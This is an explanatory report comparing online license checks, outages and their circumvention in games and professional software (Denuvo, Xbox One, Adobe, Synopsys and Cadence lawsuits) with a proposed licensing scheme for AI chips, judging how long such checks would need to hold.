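SimCity players who wanted to build alone asked why they needed a server. Lucy Bradshaw, the head of EA's studio Maxis, answered that the servers did a significant part of the game's calculations, and that offline play would take "a significant amount of engineering work". Within days a player called UKAzzer had the game running offline. UKAzzer used a mode meant for the developers' testing to get around the timer that normally disconnected players who had been offline for a while (Kato, 2013, *SimCity Modded For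 Offline Play*). Players still had to reconnect to save a city, and could not use the features that linked cities in a region.

UKAzzer then examined all the traffic between the game and the servers and concluded that a PC could have done every calculation itself, even for a whole region. MCV's *Bradshaw's "straight answers" challenged by SimCity modder* treated this as directly contradicting Bradshaw. According to PC Gamer's *Maxis*, Bradshaw conceded that Maxis could have made a limited offline mode but had rejected the idea.

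Maxis released an offline mode in 2014. Its lead engineer wrote, in a post that Sims Community's *SimCity Blog Post* (2014) reproduces, that the work took more than six and a half months. The team had to rewrite how the game saved and loaded cities, and had to move the code for regions from the servers to the player's computer, in a different programming language. A PC was powerful enough to do the servers' work, as UKAzzer found, but nobody had yet written the software for it. Bradshaw was right that this would take a lot of engineering, but it did so because Maxis had chosen to build the game around a server.

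SimCity had a timer that only checked for a connection, and region features that ran on the server. One player defeated the timer in days with a modification, but it could not replace the region features. An AI chip does its own computing, so a license server would supply only permission, as the timer did. The thousands of on-chip checks that Petrie proposes would be much harder to bypass, but also harder to remove for legitimate reasons. Ubisoft could drop its check with a patch. A government that lost interest in chip licensing would have to keep signing licenses for as long as anyone used the chips, unless the designers had included a permanent license from the start.

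### Why customers fail together

Suppose 1,000 customers each run their own license server, and each server is down one day in every 1,000. On a typical day, one customer cannot work. If they all share one equally reliable server instead, all 1,000 lose the same day. Either way, the customers lose 1,000 working days in total over 1,000 days, so average downtime doesn't show how many of them are stopped at once.

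If one neocloud goes down, its clients can rent chips from another, unless both depend on the same license server. Customers can't repair a shared server themselves, as Adobe's professional users found during an outage in 2014. When the server comes back, its customers all try to reconnect at once, which can overload it.

A grace period helps with some kinds of failure. The table shows how two possible grace periods would have affected the main outages, assuming a customer had connected just before each one began.

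| Failure | Cause | Length | One-day grace period | 30-day grace period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubisoft, March 2010 | Attack | 6.5 to 10 hours | No lockout | No lockout |
| PlayStation Network, 2011 | Security breach | About three weeks | Lockout from the second day | No lockout |
| Ubisoft, February 2012 | Planned maintenance | About two days (expected) | Lockout on the second day | No lockout |
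| Diablo III, 2012 | Launch-day overload | About a day, then on and off | New buyers locked out | New buyers locked out |
| SimCity, 2013 | Launch-day overload | Several days | New buyers locked out | New buyers locked out |

A grace period doesn't help someone who has never connected. If the license servers failed, a data center that had just installed thousands of Petrie's chips would be unable to use them, like Diablo III buyers at the midnight launch. Chips that were already running could continue on their current licenses. If those licenses lasted days, as Petrie suggests, they would have covered the attack on Ubisoft's servers but not Sony's three-week outage.

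Overload is probably the least worrying cause of server failure for chips. If a million chips each sent Petrie's 10 kilobytes once a day, the server would receive about 10 gigabytes a day, which is little for a modern data center. The companies could also have avoided the harm from maintenance by keeping a second server running during the move.

Attacks and breaches are harder to prevent. Ubisoft's attackers may have been annoyed customers, but a server that could idle AI data centers in several countries would also attract attacks from hostile governments. After a breach, the operator may have to keep its systems offline, as Sony did, until it can trust them. A licensing authority that suspected someone had stolen its signing key would have to choose between stopping every customer and continuing to accept licenses that the thief could forge.

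### Anger and sales

Diablo III broke the sales record for PC games in the same 24 hours that buyers were complaining about Error 37. Blizzard Entertainment's *Diablo III Sets PC-Game Launch Record* (2012) reported that the company sold more than 3.5 million copies on the first day, and that another 1.2 million people received the game with a subscription to World of Warcraft. The first-day figure doesn't show that buyers accepted the online check, because many had ordered in advance and paid before anything went wrong. The number of buyers also caused the failure, so high sales and angry customers were bound to occur together.

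The rest of the week is better evidence, because about 1.6 million people took up the game after the problems were well known, raising Blizzard's total from 4.7 million players to 6.3 million. Blizzard kept the policy in Diablo IV, which also requires a connection for people playing alone. That game brought in $666 million in its first five days in 2023, the best opening in the company's history, according to Blizzard Entertainment (2023).

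Ubisoft's sales are weak evidence of the opposite. Ubisoft (2011) reported that PC games made up 8% of its €871 million in sales in the year to March 2010, and 4% of €1,039 million the year after. PC sales therefore fell by about 40%, from about €70 million to about €42 million, though the real fall could be anywhere from 28% to 51% because the company rounded the percentages. Even 51% is far short of the 90% fall that the analyst Michael Pachter claimed, which PC Gamer's *Ubisoft, piracy, and the death of reason* used as evidence that customers had rebelled.

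Even the smaller fall is hard to blame on the online check. The first always-online games came out in March 2010, so their launch sales count toward the better year, and about half of that year's PC sales came in its last quarter. The PC share was back at 7% in the year to March 2012, when Ubisoft was relaxing its rules. The looser rules may have brought some customers back, but Ubisoft was also selling different new games by then. The PC Gamer column blamed late and careless PC versions as well as the DRM.

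Another reason sales are a poor measure of tolerance is that customers who wanted Diablo III could not buy a version without the check. A purchase shows only that the game was worth $60 to that person with the check included. It doesn't show how much more the person would have paid for a version without it, or how many others didn't buy the game because of it. Refund requests would be better evidence, but Blizzard's refund offer in South Korea excluded the most committed players.

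A cleaner test would compare two versions of one product that differ only in the check. Capcom came close with Bionic Commando Rearmed 2, which required a login on the PlayStation but not on the Xbox. However, different people owned the two consoles, so even complete sales figures could not separate dislike of the check from preference for one console.

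## How copy protection was broken: Denuvo on PCs and the hardware of the Xbox One

The server failures of 2010 to 2014 hurt people who had paid for their games. Whether a check also stops people who haven't paid depends mostly on where it runs. The owner of a PC controls the processor, the memory and the operating system, and can alter the data any program on the machine receives. A console maker can put the check in a chip whose code the owner cannot rewrite. In April 2026 pirates reported that they had defeated Denuvo, the best-known protection software for PC games, in every single-player game that used it. A month earlier a researcher had shown the first full compromise of the Xbox One, which went on sale in 2013.

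### What Denuvo does

Denuvo Anti-Tamper, which publishers have added to PC games since 2014, makes a game's code hard to alter. It is made by an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto. Without anti-tamper software, a cracker can find the part of a game that checks for a license and remove it. Denuvo spreads the check through the game's own code and scrambles it, so a cracker has to find and disable many pieces without breaking the game.

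The check is close to a one-time activation. When the game first starts, it contacts Denuvo's server and receives a token tied to that particular computer. The game stores the token and later checks it against the machine offline, until the owner changes the hardware or software.

Even this mild check can lock out customers. Some games accept only a limited number of changes and then refuse to run for 24 hours, according to Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone*. Linux players of Capcom's action game Pragmata ran into this because each new version of the software that let them run Windows games counted as another machine, and the limit was five. Data centers replace parts and update software all the time, so a chip license tied to the surrounding computer would cause the same trouble on a larger scale. Petrie's design avoids this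 problem by tying each license to the chip alone.

McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, explains that many publishers quietly remove Denuvo a few months after launch because it charges them for as long as a game uses it. TechSpot lists Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix among the companies that do this. These publishers use Denuvo to delay piracy, and an economist has estimated how much the delay is worth.

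### What a few weeks are worth to a publisher

William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 games that used Denuvo and came out on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. The study appeared in the journal Entertainment Computing, and heise online's *Games* summarizes it.

Comparing the revenue of cracked and uncracked games could mislead if crackers targeted the biggest hits first, because cracked games might then earn more than the others even though piracy had cost them sales. Volckmann therefore tested whether a game's price, popularity, ratings or genre predicted how soon it was cracked, and found that they did not. Volckmann could then treat the timing of a crack as random and compare the revenue of cracked games with that of similar games whose protection still held.

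A crack soon after launch cut a game's total revenue by about 20% on average, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*. Later cracks caused smaller losses. From the twelfth week, a crack or the voluntary removal of Denuvo cost almost no revenue. Across the whole sample, Volckmann estimated that Denuvo protected a mean of 15% and a median of 20% of total revenue.

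A simplified formula shows why the loss shrinks:

revenue lost = share of later sales that piracy displaces × revenue still to come when the crack appears

A game that would earn $50 million without piracy loses $10 million if a crack on launch day displaces 20% of its sales. If the crack comes after the game has earned half its money, the publisher loses 20% of the remaining $25 million, or $5 million. Most PC games have earned nearly all their revenue by the twelfth week, so a crack at that point costs the publisher little.

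The 20% figure is uncertain because the sample is small and crackers may have chosen their targets for reasons that Volckmann's data did not capture. The estimate also comes from years when pirates usually got around Denuvo with an ordinary crack. The method that spread in 2026 requires them to weaken their computer's security, so it may displace fewer sales. The falling pattern is easier to trust than the exact percentage, because it follows from how games sell.

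### The bypass beneath Windows

A hypervisor is software that runs beneath an operating system and controls what that system can learn about the hardware. Cloud companies use hypervisors to run several customers' systems on one machine. In late 2025, a collective called MKDev and a modder or group known as DenuvOwO used one to bypass Denuvo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*. Their bypass runs beneath the game, intercepts Denuvo's checks on the computer, and returns the results that a licensed machine would produce.

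The bypass leaves Denuvo's code in place, while a full crack removes or disables it. Full cracks take rare skill and separate work for each game, and in 2026 most of them came from one anonymous person, voices38. The bypass needed much less work per game because it exploited an assumption that all the protected games relied on, that the computer would report accurate information about itself.

Early versions of the bypass required users to switch off most of Windows' security protections. Later versions required less, but users still had to give software written by pirates deep access to their computers.

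On April 27, 2026, pirates' list of unbroken Denuvo games reached zero. The list counted a bypassed game as broken, and it left out games that need a server throughout play, as Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026) points out. The milestone therefore concerns checks that a PC carries out by itself and is little evidence about server-dependent games like Diablo III.

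The full cracks also came faster as the year went on. On September 5 and 6, voices38 released cracks for five games in about 24 hours, and another cracker released a sixth, according to Notebookcheck's *Mortal Kombat is 1 of 6 Denuvo games cracked in 24 hours*. None of the six had come out in 2026, so by Volckmann's estimate their publishers lost little. New releases matter more, and the time it took to crack them varied widely. Pragmata took about a month, but a new Lego Batman game was cracked almost as soon as it went on sale.

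### The 14-day tokens

The publisher 2K and Denuvo reportedly responded by adding an online check-in that disables a game if the player misses it. The basketball games NBA 2K25 and NBA 2K26 and the strategy game Marvel's Midnight Suns began to use a token that expires after 14 days. VGC's *As hackers say they’ve cracked Denuvo DRM* describes how the game then will not start until the player goes online for a new token, which lasts another 14 days.

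A token from a server is harder to imitate than a local check. In a local check, both the question and the right answer are on the pirate's machine, so anyone who can watch a licensed copy run can find out which answers to supply. Only Denuvo's server can sign a new token, because the private key never leaves it. That is why Tom's Hardware wrote that the bypass could not imitate the exchange, and that pirates would need a full crack to remove the code that requests the token.

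The signature protects the token but not the game's check of it. The game still has to determine whether the token belongs to this computer and whether 14 days have passed, and it gets the computer's identity and the date from a machine the pirate controls. This may be why Notebookcheck took the opposite view and predicted that the new tokens would have no effect on pirates.

Nobody seems to have published a test that settles the matter, and later events are inconclusive. PlayGround.ru's *DenuvOwO обновили гипервизор-взломы для Crimson Desert Enhanced, Street Fighter 6*, a Russian news item from August, reports that DenuvOwO had updated its bypass for the wrestling game WWE 2K26. That is also a 2K game, but it may not have used the 14-day token. In the same month 2K released NBA 2K27, the first game in the series for several years without Denuvo, according to PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto теряет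 клиентов* ("Irdeto is losing customers"). 2K would have had a reason to keep the new check if it was working well, but basketball games earn much of their money from online modes, which pirates cannot easily use, so 2K may simply have decided that Denuvo's fee was no longer worth paying.

Customers had complained that neither the games' store pages nor their license agreements mentioned the new requirement. Techdirt objected mainly that 2K had added it by an update after people had already bought the games. Someone who had not used a handheld PC for three weeks could find, while offline on a train, that the game would not start. The update probably missed many pirates, because those who already had a working copy had no reason to install it. If a chip maker added a check by a software update, smugglers could likewise refuse the update. To prevent that, the chip would have to stop working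 without the check from the day of sale.

A license check built into a chip can make its decision where the owner cannot easily change it. The owner of a computer containing one of Petrie's chips could delay or withhold a license, but would gain nothing by faking the date, because the chip needs no clock. An attacker would have to physically tamper with the chip or find a flaw in its design.

### A lawsuit against an unknown person

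Denuvo also sued voices38 on September 14, 2026, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, over cracks for 26 games, including Resident Evil Requiem and Hogwarts Legacy. Denuvo does not own the games, so it relied on the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 that forbids circumventing copy protection. It asked for damages and for an order against cracking any "past, present, or future video game", as VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports. Denuvo could identify the defendant only by accounts on Discord, Reddit and Steam. Voices38 replied on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal".

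The suit's quickest effect was on the members of DenuvOwO, whom it did not name. On September 27 word spread that the group had disbanded because of the suit, after releasing bypasses for more than 60 games. Sobiraj (2026), in the German report *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* ("DenuvOwO cracks are now evidently history"), wondered whether Irdeto had hoped for this side effect. One forum user believed that each release contained the source code of the bypass. If so, others could continue the group's work.

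Voices38 was harder to identify. The court allowed Denuvo to demand information from Discord, Reddit and Valve, the company that runs Steam, by November 3. Sobiraj's *Denuvo versus voices38* (2026) reports that Reddit refused and that the records held by Discord and Valve did not reveal a name. Voices38 had deleted one of the Steam accounts on the day the court approved the requests. On November 26, Denuvo asked for more time, until March 15, to seek information from internet providers and a cryptocurrency exchange. The records it had by then pointed to several countries. GRYOnline.pl's *Wydawcy gier mają dość hakera łamiącego Denuvo* reported in October that game publishers had asked the US government for help. Voices38 had meanwhile continued to release cracks.

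Investigators would find someone running thousands of diverted AI chips more easily than Denuvo can find voices38. A game cracker needs a computer and can stay anonymous, but the chip operator needs a building, a large supply of electricity and staff. If the building were in China, however, an American court order would do little, and the engineers who defeated the checks on the chips might be working for the state.

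### The Xbox One treated its owner as a possible attacker

Tony Chen, who worked on Xbox One security at Microsoft, had to protect the console from its owner, whereas security engineers usually try to protect a computer's owner from outsiders. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) compares the task to building, on hostile territory, a nuclear shelter that anyone with the right key can still enter easily.

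In *Hardening With Hardware*, a set of Microsoft slides, Weston (2018) repeats the old rule that if an attacker has unrestricted physical access to your computer, it is no longer your computer. Weston adds that Microsoft aspired to do more, and gives the protections in its consoles as an example.

Pirates had managed to modify every earlier console, so Microsoft assumed that nothing outside the Xbox One's main chip could be trusted, according to Chen's 2019 talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*. An owner might have tampered with the hard drive, the flash storage or even the working memory, so the console had to check whatever it read from them. The main chip, custom-built with the processor maker AMD, contains a small security processor that is the console's root of trust. This processor starts first and checks each layer of software before letting it run.

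The layers also limited the damage from any single flaw. Microsoft signed and encrypted each one separately and changed the keys as it released updates, so breaking one version did not let an attacker read or run the next. *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), RE//verse's summary of a talk at its security conference, explains that the one exception was the first code the security processor runs, which is burned into the chip and cannot be updated. Microsoft kept this code very small, about 19 kilobytes, and built in defenses against physical interference, such as random pauses that make its timing hard to predict.

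The Xbox One's hardware protection lasted a little over 12 years. In March 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed at RE//verse how to defeat the code burned into the chip with a fault-injection attack, which briefly disturbs the chip's power supply to make the processor err at a chosen moment. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* calls it the first successful attack at that level. Because the weakness is in the silicon, Microsoft cannot repair consoles it has already sold. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) quotes a description of the result as a complete compromise that lets an attacker run unapproved software at every level and decrypt games.

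Gaasedelen had to build tools to see what the chip was doing, and needed from 100,000 to millions of restarts to find the right moments for the attack. Even with the right timing, the attack succeeded only about once in 10,000 tries. It works only on the original model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls it impractical for widespread use. Microsoft had stopped making the console in 2020, so it lost almost no sales.

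Twelve years may overstate how strong the protection was, because it also depends on how hard people tried to break it. Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to break in. Many of the console's games also came out for PC, where pirates had easier targets. AI chips would attract better-funded attackers with a stronger motive. But other consoles of the same generation did not last as long, and Gaasedelen's attack took a lot of work even after a decade of improvement in the tools.

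### How Sony gave away a signing key

Like the Xbox One, Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, ran only software that carried the console maker's digital signature, but its protection failed at a different point. In December 2010, the hacker group fail0verflow showed at a conference in Berlin that anyone could work out one of Sony's private signing keys from signatures Sony had already published.

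Sony's signature scheme requires the signer to choose a new secret random number for each signature. The signature depends on the message, the private key and that number, so an outsider with one signature has one equation with two unknowns and cannot solve it. Sony used the same number every time, so a second signature gave a second equation with the same two unknowns, and ordinary algebra then gave the private key. With the key, people could sign their own software and the console would accept it as Sony's. Sony could not simply switch to a new key, because consoles already in people's homes had the matching public key built in.

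Attackers obtained Sony's private key without stealing anything from its offices, even though the mathematics of the signature was sound. A licensing authority for chips would face the same danger on a larger scale, since it would constantly send out signed licenses, some of them to buyers who wanted to break the system and could collect as many as they liked. Modern signing methods avoid Sony's mistake by calculating the number from the message and the private key, but they help only if the authority implements them correctly. Petrie's chips, like Sony's consoles, would have the public key built in, so replacing the key would mean replacing the chips.

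### How long chips would have to hold out

A game publisher needs copy protection to last about three months because it earns its money when it sells the game. A diverted AI chip is useful to its holder for as long as it runs, so a late attack can still unlock every chip sold before it.

As a rough illustration of the difference, suppose a manufacturer sells the same number of one chip every month for two years, each chip works for five years, and the design never changes. The table gives the share of the chips' combined working life that would remain when somebody found a way to disable the check.

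| Time from first sale to attack | Working life still ahead |
|---|---|
| 12 weeks | More than 99% |
| 1 year | 95% |
| 3 years | 60% |
| 5 years | 20% |
| 7 years | None |

These figures overstate the harm in the later years, because an old chip falls further behind new ones each year. The manufacturer could also repair the flaw in chips it had not yet sold. Still, a delay that would satisfy any game publisher would be almost useless for chips, where the check would need to last for several years. The Xbox One's protection lasted that long, but Denuvo's rarely did for a popular game.

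The Xbox One also benefited because a physical attack has to be repeated on each device, whereas one person can crack a PC game and everyone else can copy the result for free. That deters people with a $500 console more than it would deter smugglers. If a technician needed a full day to open one AI chip, 40 technicians could open 10,000, the scale that Petrie wants to prevent, in about a year. If the chips were worth $30,000 each, a smuggler would be paying 40 salaries to unlock $300 million of hardware. Petrie's thousands of separate blocks are meant to make each chip take much longer than a day. Only tests on real chips could show whether they would, since one disturbance to a shared power supply might affect many blocks at once.

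An attacker using a fault like the one in the Xbox One would presumably have to interfere again each time the device started, because the burned-in code doesn't change. This would be less of an obstacle on a server, which can run for months, than on a console, which its owner restarts almost every day. Location checks are more vulnerable, because an attacker who extracted a chip's secret key once could fake its replies for years.

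## Professional software subscriptions: Adobe's monthly check and license reporting used in court

Most customers in the cases so far were playing games at home. Designers and engineers earn their living with software, so a failed check costs them money. Adobe's design programs check in online and stop working if a subscriber stays offline too long. Some chip-design programs instead send their maker evidence of unlicensed use, and the maker then negotiates or sues.

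### The end of permanent licenses

On May 6, 2013, Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, announced that it would develop its design programs only for Creative Cloud, a subscription service it had launched a year earlier. Customers could still buy a permanent license for Creative Suite 6, but eWeek reported that Adobe had no plans for a successor. The most complete edition cost $2,599, or about four years of Creative Cloud's $50 monthly fee, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Photoshop's future*. Stratechery's *Adobe's Subscription Model & Why Platform Owners Should Care* listed steadier revenue and less piracy among the obvious reasons for the change.

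A student, Derek Schoffstall, started a petition the same day, *Eliminate the mandatory "creative cloud" subscription model*. It had 13,897 signatures ten days later (Thacker 2013, *14,000 petition Adobe to revive the Creative Suites*) and eventually drew almost 40,000 (Bill Bennett, *Adobe Creative Cloud sparks customer backlash*). The petition was mainly about money, accusing Adobe of "robbing" small businesses and freelancers by making expensive software cost even more in the long run. The signatures are therefore better evidence that customers disliked renting than that they disliked the online check. Schoffstall told Truthout that Adobe had probably expected the backlash and might not be affected at all (*Adobe's Creative Cloud Sparks Thunderous Revolt*), and Adobe kept the policy.

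Photoshop CC, the first subscription-only version, came out in June 2013, and cracked copies were circulating within a day, according to PictureCorrect's *Adobe's New Photoshop CC has been Cracked and Pirated Widely*. Some people had expected the required regular check-ins with Adobe to make the program hard to pirate. But both Photoshop and the code that checked the subscription ran on the customer's own computer, so a cracker who disabled that code had no reason to contact Adobe again.

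Adobe's subscriptions kept growing despite the petition and the crack. The company had just over half a million paying members when it made the announcement. By late June it had 700,000, including 221,000 who had joined in the latest quarter, and it was aiming for 1.25 million by the end of the year (ChannelLife Australia's *Pirated Adobe Creative Cloud hits 700,000 subs* (2013)). By February 2014 it had 1.84 million paid subscriptions, according to a Reuters figure that the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted in its news service.

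As with Diablo III, this growth doesn't show that customers accepted the check, because nobody could buy the new versions without it. Vanderbilt University's departments, for example, could buy permanent licenses at a discount under a contract due to expire in September 2013. The university told them that anyone who needed new releases would have to subscribe.

### How long a subscriber can stay offline

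PictureCorrect's report from the launch describes a check every 30 days. Adobe's *Internet connectivity, offline grace period, and reminders* currently lets annual subscribers keep using the programs for another 99 days after a missed check, and month-to-month subscribers for another 30. A forum answer to Mike (2017) gives the same limits, so Adobe has barely changed them in at least nine years.

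How long a customer can really stay offline depends on when the last check took place, as a forum user explained in *What is the actual policy for offline use*:

time offline = days left until the next check + grace period

An annual subscriber whose computer checked in this morning could work offline for 129 days, 30 until the next check is due and 99 after that. If the next check were due tomorrow, the same subscriber would have about 100 days. Month-to-month subscribers have roughly 30 to 60 days. Some individual subscribers have less time because Adobe may shorten the interval between checks to as little as five days, depending on billing and where the customer bought the software.

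An annual subscriber first sees a request to connect after 30 days offline and can dismiss it. The request returns a month later, and from day 99 it appears every day. After day 129 the program will open offline one more time, presumably so that the customer can finish or export work.

Microsoft 365, the subscription version of Microsoft's Office programs, allows less time offline but has a milder penalty for exceeding the limit. It must connect at least every 30 days. If it doesn't, users can still open and print their documents, but cannot edit them or create new ones until the computer reconnects.

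Adobe can allow long gaps between license checks because a customer who stops paying and stays offline for four months costs it about $200 in fees. A regulator could also allow long gaps for chips. If a chip works for five years, a smuggler who could never renew its license would get only 7% of that time from a 129-day allowance. But four months on 10,000 chips is enough to train a large AI model. The licenses lasting days that Petrie suggests make more sense if the aim is to prevent a particular training run, while Adobe's terms would be adequate if the aim were only to make smuggling unprofitable.

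Some customers can't connect to the internet at all. Adobe's *Internet connectivity and offline grace period* explains that Acrobat can be activated offline only under a special contract for isolated computers. Data centers that keep their machines off outside networks would probably ask for a similar exemption unless they could bring in licenses by hand, as Petrie proposes. A government would then have to decide which buyers to trust with an exemption.

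### The login failure of May 2014

On Wednesday, May 14, 2014, Adobe's login system failed during routine database maintenance. Adobe first acknowledged the problem on Twitter at 2:22 p.m. California time and announced 20 hours later that it had found the cause, according to PrintWeek's *Adobe Creative Cloud users suffer 24 hour outage*. Service returned at about 5 p.m. on Thursday. Reports at the time put the length of the outage at 24 to 28 hours, and 27 hours best fits Adobe's own messages.

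Because the programs checked licenses only every 30 days, a one-day outage should have stopped almost nobody who already had them. Adobe told The Next Web that most users who had logged in beforehand were unaffected (*Adobe says day-long Creative Cloud outage was not a security issue*, 2014). During the outage, an Adobe support manager told members of a video editors' forum that they should still be able to work, and one member replied that the programs were running normally but would not sync (Clark (2014), in *Creative Cloud Login Issues*). That member had also noticed that Adobe's own help forums, where customers would normally ask about a login failure, seemed to be down.

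Others could not work. Staff at RedShark News, a website about video production, rarely used Photoshop or the video editor Premiere Pro. When they opened the programs that day, they were asked to sign in, the sign-in failed, and they were told to try again later (RedShark News, *Adobe's Creative Cloud Outage*, 2014). Reagan's *Adobe Creative Cloud Glitch Locks Out Users from Apps* (2014) collected complaints from subscribers facing deadlines, one of whom suggested that Adobe must assume its customers are thieves whenever its own system fails.

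A reader of Reagan's article pointed out that customers' monthly checks fall on different dates, so some are always due. If 1.84 million subscriptions each had one check every 30 days, about 61,000 would come due on an average day. But a check that failed because of the outage should have started the grace period, which RedShark's staff did not get. More likely, their programs had lost the record of who was using them and could not apply a grace period without a login. Adobe's apology did not explain why the staff got no grace period. A grace period helps only if the product can confirm it without contacting the server, even after a restart or a long time unused.

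No grace period could have helped customers whose work ran on Adobe's servers. Martin (2014) reported in *Adobe recovering from massive Creative Cloud failure* that the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, could not publish its interactive edition. People also had trouble downloading new software or reaching files they kept online, according to BBC News' *Adobe apologises for global Creative Cloud failure*.

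The BBC also noted that Adobe had not offered compensation. A prorated refund on a $50 monthly fee would have been about $1.70. A freelancer who bills $50 an hour would lose $400 by missing an eight-hour day, more than 200 times as much. Chip customers would face the same gap between losses and compensation if their contracts limited compensation to the price of the license.

RedShark proposed a "freewheel" option that would let subscribers keep access to their projects during an outage until their paid period ran out. Adobe would not have to distinguish a broken server from a customer who had unplugged the network cable, because the program would behave the same way in both cases. However, Adobe couldn't enforce anything until the paid period ended, up to a year later. Adobe now handles outages similarly. Adobe's *Can't access Creative Cloud services* describes a notification that tells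 users their program will keep running but some features may be unavailable.

### Why most designers stayed

Martin mentions customers who left Adobe for programs that did not depend on the internet. But Bennett wrote that Adobe had a near monopoly on software for design professionals, and that the alternatives were often unsatisfactory and rarely as complete. In *Petition* (2013), a discussion on a forum for type designers, one participant asked why more people weren't calling for alternatives. Another answered that they had all tried at some point to save money with free programs such as GIMP and Inkscape.

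File formats make it harder to leave Adobe. A magazine may have ten years of layouts in Adobe's formats, and its printer and freelancers will expect files in those formats. A designer who switches must still exchange work with people who use Adobe's programs. The magazine's staff also have years of practice with Adobe's menus and shortcuts, and new employees learned the same programs at college.

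The price also matters less to a business than to a hobbyist. A freelancer who bills $50 an hour earns back the monthly fee in the first hour, and a company can treat it as a routine expense. The petition's complaint about cost was strongest for people who had bought one version and kept it for many years, since they now had to keep paying for upgrades they had been happy to skip. Frequent upgraders had less to lose. The subscription also made every customer depend on Adobe remaining free to serve them, as users in Venezuela discovered in 2019.

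A designer paying $50 a month could not negotiate a different license check. Companies that spend far more on software often can, and makers of chip-design software usually let customers run the license server themselves.

### Reports of unlicensed copies

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design and test chips and circuit boards. *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Yunjing Intelligent Innovation (Shenzhen) Co., Ltd* (2026), a federal court order from the Northern District of California in a dispute over EDA software, describes how Cadence controls the use of its programs. A customer installs a license manager, usually on its own server. Cadence then generates a license file that works only on that server and limits the number of people using each program at once to the number of licenses the customer has for it.

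An honest customer could therefore keep working through an outage at Cadence, but a dishonest user can pass the check with a modified copy of the program and a counterfeit license file.

Cadence therefore has a second system, which it calls Phone Home. It detects tampering and sends the company information about unauthorized use. Synopsys, another large maker of EDA software, uses something similar. These reporting checks produce evidence that the maker can use to demand payment.

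### Synopsys against Ubiquiti

Synopsys sued Ubiquiti Networks, a California maker of networking equipment, on February 3, 2017. An August 2017 order in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc.* (Northern District of California) sets out the allegations. In autumn 2013, a Ubiquiti employee told Synopsys that Ubiquiti was interested in buying 21 licenses. Synopsys granted a 90-day trial license for one program on two computers in San Jose. According to Synopsys, Ubiquiti and its Hong Kong subsidiary, which had an office in Taiwan, then used counterfeit license keys to run that program and others without paying.

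The software sent Synopsys the network addresses and names of the computers using counterfeit keys. Synopsys counted at least 39,000 uses, linked to at least 15 user names, some of which matched employees' names. It said it discovered the use in March 2016, about two years after the first alleged use. It told Ubiquiti to stop in May 2016 and alleged that the use continued afterward.

Only 626 of the 39,000 entries showed a US internet address, and nearly all the rest showed one in Taiwan. US copyright law does not cover acts that take place entirely abroad, so Ubiquiti argued that the Taiwanese computers were irrelevant. But those computers were servers that employees could use from anywhere, and the reports recorded the server's location, not the user's. At least one employee had run the software on them from California. In January 2018 the Northern District of California ruled that Ubiquiti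 could not exclude evidence about the Taiwanese computers just because they were abroad.

Location verification for chips would have the same blind spot, so it would do little about the remote use that Senator Scott complained about in December.

Ubiquiti and its subsidiary replied that the reporting tool was itself illegal. They called it "spyware" and said Synopsys had hidden it and shared their confidential data with an outside compliance firm, whose sister company demanded exorbitant fees from Ubiquiti's chief executive. They also alleged that Synopsys had known about the use for two and a half years and waited so it could claim more money. Synopsys pointed to a notice that anyone downloading the software had to click through, which disclosed that its products communicated with Synopsys to detect piracy. In March 2018 the judge found the fraud theory implausible and dismissed the subsidiary's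 spyware claims (Orrick, 2018, *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc*). The judge also denied Ubiquiti's request to add the same claims, but left it free to try again.

In October 2018 Synopsys accused Ubiquiti of destroying tens of thousands of relevant files. Ubiquiti said the destruction was unintentional (Law360's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al*). The companies settled on January 17, 2019. Ubiquiti paid $18 million and accepted a permanent court order barring any unlicensed use of Synopsys's software, without admitting liability, according to Ubiquiti Networks (2019). The payment was about 6% of Ubiquiti's revenue for one quarter, or roughly $460 for each alleged use.

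Through license reporting, Synopsys got money and a court order without shutting down anyone's software, so it did not risk locking out a paying customer by mistake. But almost five years passed between the first alleged counterfeit key and the settlement, which is about the working life of an AI chip. A late payment can compensate a software company for unpaid license fees, but a fine cannot undo five years of computing that an export regulator meant to prevent.

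### A defendant in China

Almost all the users in the Cadence case were outside the United States. In 2025 Cadence sued Yunjing, a Shenzhen company that makes robot vacuum cleaners under the name Narwal, in California. Cadence's data showed more than 200,000 unauthorized uses between January 2022 and July 2025, under at least 80 user names tied to narwal.com email addresses. Cadence had written to the company by 2024 at the latest to ask for an audit, and says it got no cooperation.

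Narwal's lawyers argued that the company had no staff or equipment in the United States, and that its employees had downloaded the software from a third party's website. On March 17, 2026, the judge let the case go ahead. The judge reasoned that the license file and the license manager together formed the protection, and that because Cadence creates and keeps its license files in California, bypassing them counted as conduct in the United States. The website's installer had also clicked "I agree" automatically, which the judge held was enough, at this early stage, to bind Narwal to Cadence's contract and its choice of California courts. Narwal's job advertisements for engineers skilled in Cadence's programs helped to suggest that managers knew what their staff were using. Nobody has yet proved the allegations at trial.

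Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes the result as right but its implications as "sweeping", because any seller whose check runs partly through an American server could sue people anywhere in the world for bypassing it. A chip license signed in California might give American courts a similar reach, but the Act protects copyrighted works, and the judge did not have to decide whether it would cover permission to run a chip.

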